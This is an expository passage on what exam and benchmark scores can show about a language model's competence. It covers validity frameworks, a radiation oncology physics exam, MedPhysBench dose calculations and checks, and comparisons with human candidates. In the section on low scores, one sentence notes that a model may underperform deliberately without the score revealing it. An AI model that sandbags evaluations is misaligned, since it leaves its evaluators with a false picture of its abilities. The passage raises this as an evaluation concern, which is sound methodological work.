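The interaction measures whether the role has a different effect when the model explains its answers:

interaction = (84 − 81) − (77 − 76) = 2 points

In this example, the role adds 1 point to answer-only responses and 3 points to explained ones. A tester who compared only the plain answer-only prompt with the combined one would find a gain of 8 points and might credit all of it to the role.

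The interaction is harder to measure than either effect. If 13% of the marks change between any two neighbouring cells of the table, and these changes are independent, each effect has a margin of about 1.6 points. The interaction has a margin of 3.2 points, because it is calculated by subtracting one uncertain difference from another rather than averaging the two. The experiment would show that explaining helps and that the role probably does, but not whether they reinforce each other. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the effects would take four times as many questions.

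All four prompts should use the same answer format and extraction rule, and the tester should switch off hidden reasoning or record how much each prompt produces. A third column of prompts that neither ask for nor forbid an explanation would test whether a role helps mainly by leading the model to write out its reasoning. The role can't have that effect in the other two columns, because answer-only prompts forbid written reasoning and explained prompts already ask for it.

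## What an exam score can show about competence

Suppose a model answers 97 of 100 questions correctly on a radiation oncology physics exam. A hospital might conclude that the model knows the subject, that it could check a physicist's calculations, or even that it could do a physicist's job. Each of these conclusions needs more evidence beyond the score than the one before it.

### From an answer to a decision

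An exam can be valid for one purpose and not for another. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) treats validity as a property of what a score means, which depends on the questions, the test-takers and the context. Researchers therefore have to investigate whether a score means the same thing for a new group of test-takers. This applies to language models too, which are newer and less familiar test-takers than the groups of people Messick had in mind.

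Michael Kane, then research director of the US National Conference of Bar Examiners, explained in *The Role of Licensure Tests*, published in The Bar Examiner, how to test whether exam scores support conclusions about a candidate's readiness for practice. An examiner draws such a conclusion from the candidate's answers through a chain of inferences, and a flaw in any of them weakens the conclusion. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to Kane's framework, names four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications.

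Scoring turns the model's responses into the figure of 97%. Messick describes two ways a score can mislead. A test is easier for reasons unrelated to the subject when its format gives clues, such as correct options that are longer than the others, or when the candidate already knows the material, as with leaked questions. A test can also be harder for unrelated reasons, such as difficult reading passages in a science exam for people or a strict answer format in an exam for models.

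Generalisation extends the result from these 100 questions to the whole syllabus. With 97 correct answers, the 95% interval for the model's accuracy on similar questions runs from about 92% to 99%. The intervals for single topics are much wider. The exam that Holmes and colleagues wrote has only 12 questions on safety, quality assurance and radiation protection, so even a perfect score on them is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 76%.

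Concluding that a model can do the real work because it knows the syllabus is extrapolation. An exam question supplies the relevant facts in a few lines, while a medical physicist may have to find them in a patient's record and notice that one of them looks wrong. A test that leaves out important parts of an ability has what Messick calls construct underrepresentation. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that their exam doesn't represent the detailed daily work of medical physicists.

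Finally, deciding whether to use the model requires information that an exam score doesn't provide. If the model got 97% of real calculations right, it would get 30 in every 1,000 wrong. Whether a hospital could accept that depends on how much harm the errors would do, who would catch them and how many errors the staff make without the model.

### Why the argument works better for people

Licensing bodies rely on exams partly because the alternatives are difficult. Candidates are hard to judge by watching them at work, because people's performance varies a lot from one task to the next. Kane's article in The Bar Examiner describes a three-year attempt by the US National Board of Medical Examiners to rate medical students at the bedside. When two observers rated the same student in different situations, they agreed no more often than they would have by chance. Examiners also can't easily check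 whether exam scores predict later performance at work, because candidates who fail never get to practise.

Both obstacles are smaller for a language model. A tester can give it thousands of past cases without putting a client at risk, and can give the same cases to models that failed the exam. Testers therefore have less reason to settle for an exam when judging a model than when judging a person.

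Licensing bodies also typically require education and supervised experience as well as one or more exams, according to Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025) in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*. Kane describes the skills on a bar exam as "necessary, but not sufficient" for effective practice. Lawyers need to know contract law to avoid putting clients at risk, but that knowledge doesn't make them good negotiators. The exam doesn't need to cover every skill, because teachers assess a wider range over several years, including through projects that take months. A model that takes only the exam hasn't gone through any of these other checks.

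Abilities also tend to go together in people, which lets an examiner infer more from a score than the exam tested directly. If exam results and job performance have a correlation of r, and both are measured in standard deviations from the average, then

expected job performance = r × exam result

If exam scores and job performance correlate at r = 0.5, an examiner would expect a candidate who scores two standard deviations above average on the exam to perform one standard deviation above average at work. But that correlation describes the people researchers studied to estimate it. A model may recall more physics than any of them and still fail at something they all do easily, such as noticing that two patients' records have been swapped. The correlation for models has to be estimated from data on models.

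Some licensing bodies limit how their scores may be used. NABP, the association of US pharmacy boards, says its licensing exam is for classifying individuals as competent or not competent for entry-level practice, and that any other use of the scores is unsupported and therefore not valid. A model's score on the exam can still be meaningful, but anyone who draws a conclusion from it has to supply new evidence to support that conclusion.

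### Comparing models with human candidates

When Martínez compared GPT-4 only with people who had passed the bar exam, its overall score was at about the 48th percentile and its essay score was at about the 15th. People who passed are the right comparison group for a claim about lawyers, and essays are the part of the exam most like a lawyer's written work.

Reporting a model's percentile, even a correct one, uses the exam for something it wasn't designed to do. Kane explains that licensing isn't meant to rank candidates by the quality of their future service. A bar exam identifies people who lack essential knowledge and skills, and among those who have them, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better work. So a model that outscores 90% of candidates may not be a better lawyer than 90% of them.

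On the radiation oncology exam, GPT-4's average score was higher than the average of nine medical physicists. Four of the nine were board-certified, three were residents and two were research fellows. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (Ding, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) describes them as practising medical physicists, which may lead readers to imagine a more experienced group.

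Holmes and colleagues also scored each group on its most common answer to each question. This raised the physicists' score by 23 percentage points and GPT-4's by only one, so the physicists as a team did far better than GPT-4.

Voting helps when people make different mistakes. Suppose nine people each have a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, independently of one another. The probability that at least five of them are right is

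Σₖ₌₅⁹ C(9, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ = 90%

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from nine. If all nine always gave the same answer, the vote would be right only 70% of the time. GPT-4's five runs were close to this second case. They agreed so often that a vote could change the result on only 19 of the 100 questions.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because it sets nine different people against repeated runs of one model. Holmes and colleagues concede that a single physicist who took the exam five times might also repeat the same mistakes. They argue that this matters little, since hospitals can consult many physicists but there were few models as capable as GPT-4. That argument is weaker now that several companies offer strong models. A vote among different models would be a fairer comparison with a group of people, though the models may share mistakes too.

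Ding and colleagues report that the team lost its advantage in a 2024 test, when OpenAI's o1-preview scored higher than the physicists' majority vote on the same questions with their options shuffled. This result doesn't show that o1-preview could replace a team of physicists.

Holmes and colleagues suggest instead that the exam may test superficial knowledge. GPT-4 did well on it but almost certainly couldn't do a physicist's job, so they think the profession may need to re-evaluate its certification. That conclusion doesn't follow if certification also requires training and supervised work, because an exam can test essential knowledge without testing everything a physicist needs. The concern is more serious for certificates that depend on an exam alone, and Margolis and colleagues note that many certifications require no particular education or experience.

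### How benchmark designers support their claims

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how well designers of language model benchmarks had established this. They searched 46,114 conference papers, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. Nearly all of the 445 had a weakness in at least one area.

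| What the paper does | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it sets out to measure | 78.2% |
| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compares the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Less than 10% |

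These shares are approximate because judging a paper's methods is partly subjective. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even so, fewer than a third of the papers include comparisons with realistic settings, which bear most directly on extrapolation.

Among their eight recommendations, Bean and colleagues advise test designers to define precisely the ability being tested and to state which parts of it the test leaves out. Designers should also keep other skills from affecting the score, for example by testing separately whether a model can follow the required format. They also say that the questions should be a representative sample of the task, and that anyone who reuses an older exam should report its limitations.

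Exams written for people often don't contain a representative sample of questions. The review's example is AIME, a US mathematics competition that uses numbers that are easy to work with because calculators are banned. A good score on AIME wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. The half-life question on the physics exam also has a round answer, exactly 3 hours.

One response to faulty benchmarks is to combine many of them. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, estimates the abilities behind a collection of scores. Psychologists do this with latent factor models, which treat each test score as the result of a hidden ability plus measurement error. For language models, the hidden ability that comes out of this calculation is often little more than a stand-in for the model's size, since larger models tend to do better at everything.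 Kearns therefore includes size in the calculation. With only one ability, a simplified version would be

ability of a model = b × log(number of parameters) + what size doesn't explain

score on a test = w × ability + measurement error

where b is the effect of size and w is how strongly the test depends on the ability. Kearns fitted a version with several abilities to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. It fitted the data better than an ordinary latent factor model. It also predicted results on tests left out of the fitting more accurately than an existing method based on the relationship between size and performance.

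Kearns argues that combining many measurements should improve the estimate of an ability even if individual benchmarks have problems. This works for errors that differ between benchmarks, but not for errors they share. If every benchmark has a shared error with variance s² and a separate error with variance e², the variance of the error in the average of J benchmarks is

s² + e²/J

If s is 4 points and e is 6, the typical error is 7.2 points with one benchmark and 4.5 with nine, and adding more benchmarks can't bring it below 4. For example, if all the benchmarks consist of short questions that supply every relevant fact, averaging their scores won't show how well a model performs when facts are missing. Kearns's predictions were also for scores on other benchmarks, not for performance at work.

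### Calculating a dose and checking one

MedPhysBench comes closer to a physicist's work than a multiple-choice exam does. Nusrat tested 12 models, which had to calculate quantities such as the machine setting that delivers the prescribed dose, and give a number with a unit.

Medical physicists also check one another's calculations, so Nusrat tested the models on this. They saw the same data with either a colleague's full worksheet or only the colleague's result. Half the calculations were correct and half contained one planted error. The table shows what seven of the models did when they saw the result without the worksheet.

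| Model | Own calculations correct | Wrong results caught | Correct results flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 97% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.7% | 99% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 93.5% | 95% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.7% | 97% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.8% | 90% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.3% | 95% | 71% |

Models that calculated well generally checked well. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between calculation score and checking score (the share of wrong results caught minus the share of correct results flagged as wrong) is about 0.89. A score on one task can therefore be a good guide to which models will do better on a related task, but it is a poorer guide to how well a particular model will do. The calculation scores of gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Large 3 are less than a point apart, but Mistral flagged 85% of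 correct results as wrong, compared with 25% for gpt-oss-120b.

Being able to do a calculation doesn't guarantee being able to check it. Nusrat looked more closely at one correction, which is needed because a beam gets weaker with distance from its source. For a machine calibrated at one distance and used at another, the dose rate has to be multiplied by

((100 + d) / 100)²

where d is the depth in centimetres at which the dose is highest. If d is 1.5 cm, the factor is 1.03, and a physicist who leaves it out will set the machine to deliver 3% too much radiation. At some beam energies, the error reaches 6.5%.

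Claude Opus 5.5 made this correction in all 20 of its own calculations and noticed the omission in all 20 worksheets that left it out. When it saw only a colleague's final results, it accepted 6 of 20 wrong ones and flagged 6 of 20 correct ones. For five of the correct results it flagged, it proposed a number that left out the correction, so it had sometimes dropped the correction when recalculating. Nusrat designed this test after seeing similar failures in the main results, so it doesn't show how often they occur in general. Even for this one calculation, the 95% interval for the rate of accepting wrong results runs from about 15% to 52%.

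A model can also have a high average score and still get one task wrong almost every time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 93.7% overall but left out the same correction in 19 of 20 calculations that needed it. Some of its answers stated that no correction was necessary. Nusrat concludes that hospitals should test a model on the calculations they will use.

The usefulness of a check also depends on how common errors are. If a share q of the calculations are wrong, and a model catches a share t of the wrong ones and flags a share f of the correct ones, then

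share of warnings that are right = q·t / (q·t + (1 − q)·f)

GPT-6 Luna catches 95% of wrong results and flags 12% of correct ones. In the test, where half of the results were wrong, 89% of its warnings were right. If only 1% were wrong, as might be the case in a hospital, about 7% of its warnings would be right, and a physicist would soon learn to ignore them.

MedPhysBench still leaves out much of a physicist's job. The models received every input they needed, and all the inputs were correct. No physicist has taken the test under the same conditions, so nobody knows how a human expert would score.

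### From correct answers to useful work

Many models give advice to someone who then decides what to do. In a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK, released in 2025, Andrew Bean and others tested whether such advice helps people make medical decisions. Participants read descriptions of medical problems, named conditions that might explain them, and decided what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used its usual sources.

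Given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models did so in less than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, respectively, which was no better than the control group. Users often left out important details, and the models' replies mixed good suggestions with bad ones. Whoever writes an exam question has already selected the details that matter.

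These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. A higher exam score wouldn't show whether they are, because a model can't ask for any during an exam. Kearns cites the study as a warning that overestimating a model's abilities can lead to medical harm.

Models have done well on some real tasks in radiation oncology. Ding and colleagues describe a system that used GPT-4 to standardize the names of organs and other structures in 600 patients' treatment plans. It got 96.0% to 98.5% of the names right, depending on the part of the body. Another system, built on GPT-4o, searched the records of 895 patients for cancer recurrence and a complication of radiotherapy. Experts reviewed the cases where it disagreed with the hospital's registry and found that most of the disagreements were errors in the registry. After this review, the system's accuracy was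 about 95% to 96%.

These figures are much higher than GPT-4's average of about 76% on the physics exam, but the tasks were different and the renaming system had excerpts from the standard to work from. Another task in the review was to propose a course of treatment from a diagnosis. Clinicians considered a little over 60% of the proposals from smaller, specially trained models acceptable. An exam percentage therefore can't serve as an estimate of the percentage a model will get right at work. (The review's authors helped to build several of the systems they describe.)

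Exam scores can still help predict performance. Research suggests that doctors' scores on Canada's qualifying exams predict how well the doctors later perform. For models, the rankings on MedPhysBench and Kearns's results suggest that abilities are related across tasks, at least when the tasks are similar. A hospital choosing among 20 models could reasonably use exam scores to pick five for closer testing. It would then need trials on its own work to choose one or decide against all five.

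### What a low score means

A low score on a licensing exam usually supports a firmer conclusion about a person than a high one. Candidates who do badly probably lack something essential, while those who do well may still lack something the exam didn't test. A model's low score is harder to interpret, because it shows only that the model didn't answer the questions correctly in the conditions the tester chose. A high score shows that the model can answer them in at least one set of conditions, unless it relied on leaked questions or clues in the options.

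A low score may have causes unrelated to knowledge of the subject, such as a confusing prompt or a scoring program that couldn't read the answers. Some models also score lower when hidden reasoning is switched off or a token limit cuts off their responses. Claude Fable 5.1 got only 90.0% of the MedPhysBench calculations right, partly because its provider's safety filter blocked 15 of the 300 requests as violations of a policy on cyberattacks. Another 11 responses broke off early for unknown reasons. Fable got 98.5% of the remaining calculations right. The 98.5% is a better measure of whether the model can do the calculations, but the 90.0% matters to a hospital that would use the model through the same provider.

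Missing tools can have a similar effect. GPT-4 had no calculator for the radiation oncology exam, and the models Nusrat tested couldn't run code. Some models did badly on MRI-Eval's questions about a manufacturer's equipment but might do well with the manual. If a model would have the manual at work, its score without the manual is weak evidence of how it would perform there.

A model may also underperform deliberately, and the score alone won't reveal this.

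A low score is more likely to reflect a lack of ability if the tester has ruled out other explanations by trying several prompts, leaving hidden reasoning on, allowing enough tokens, reading a sample of the responses and providing the tools that the job would provide. In one such check, Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 6 of the 20 calculations with more reasoning, up from 1, but it left out the distance correction in all 14 that it still got wrong.

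### Claims and the evidence they need

The table lists claims that someone might make about the model that scored 97% on the physics exam. Each claim requires the evidence in its own row and in all the rows above it, except that claims about a single task or about helping people don't require a comparison with exam candidates.

| Claim | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| The model answers these items under this prompt | The exact prompt and settings, a hand check of how the program read the responses, and a check of the answer key |
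| It answers questions like these | Enough new questions from across the syllabus, several wordings of the prompt, and a confidence interval |
| It knows the subject | Correct answers without options to choose from, and explanations that experts have marked |
| It does better than human candidates | Scores from a clearly described group of people who took the same exam under comparable conditions |
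| It can do one task from the job | Results on real examples of that task, including rare and faulty cases, compared with those of professionals |
| It helps people to do the task | A trial that compares people working with the model and people working without it |
| It can do the job | Results on all the job's main tasks over a long period of supervised work, with a record of its errors, the harm they caused or could have caused, and whether it asked for help when it needed to |
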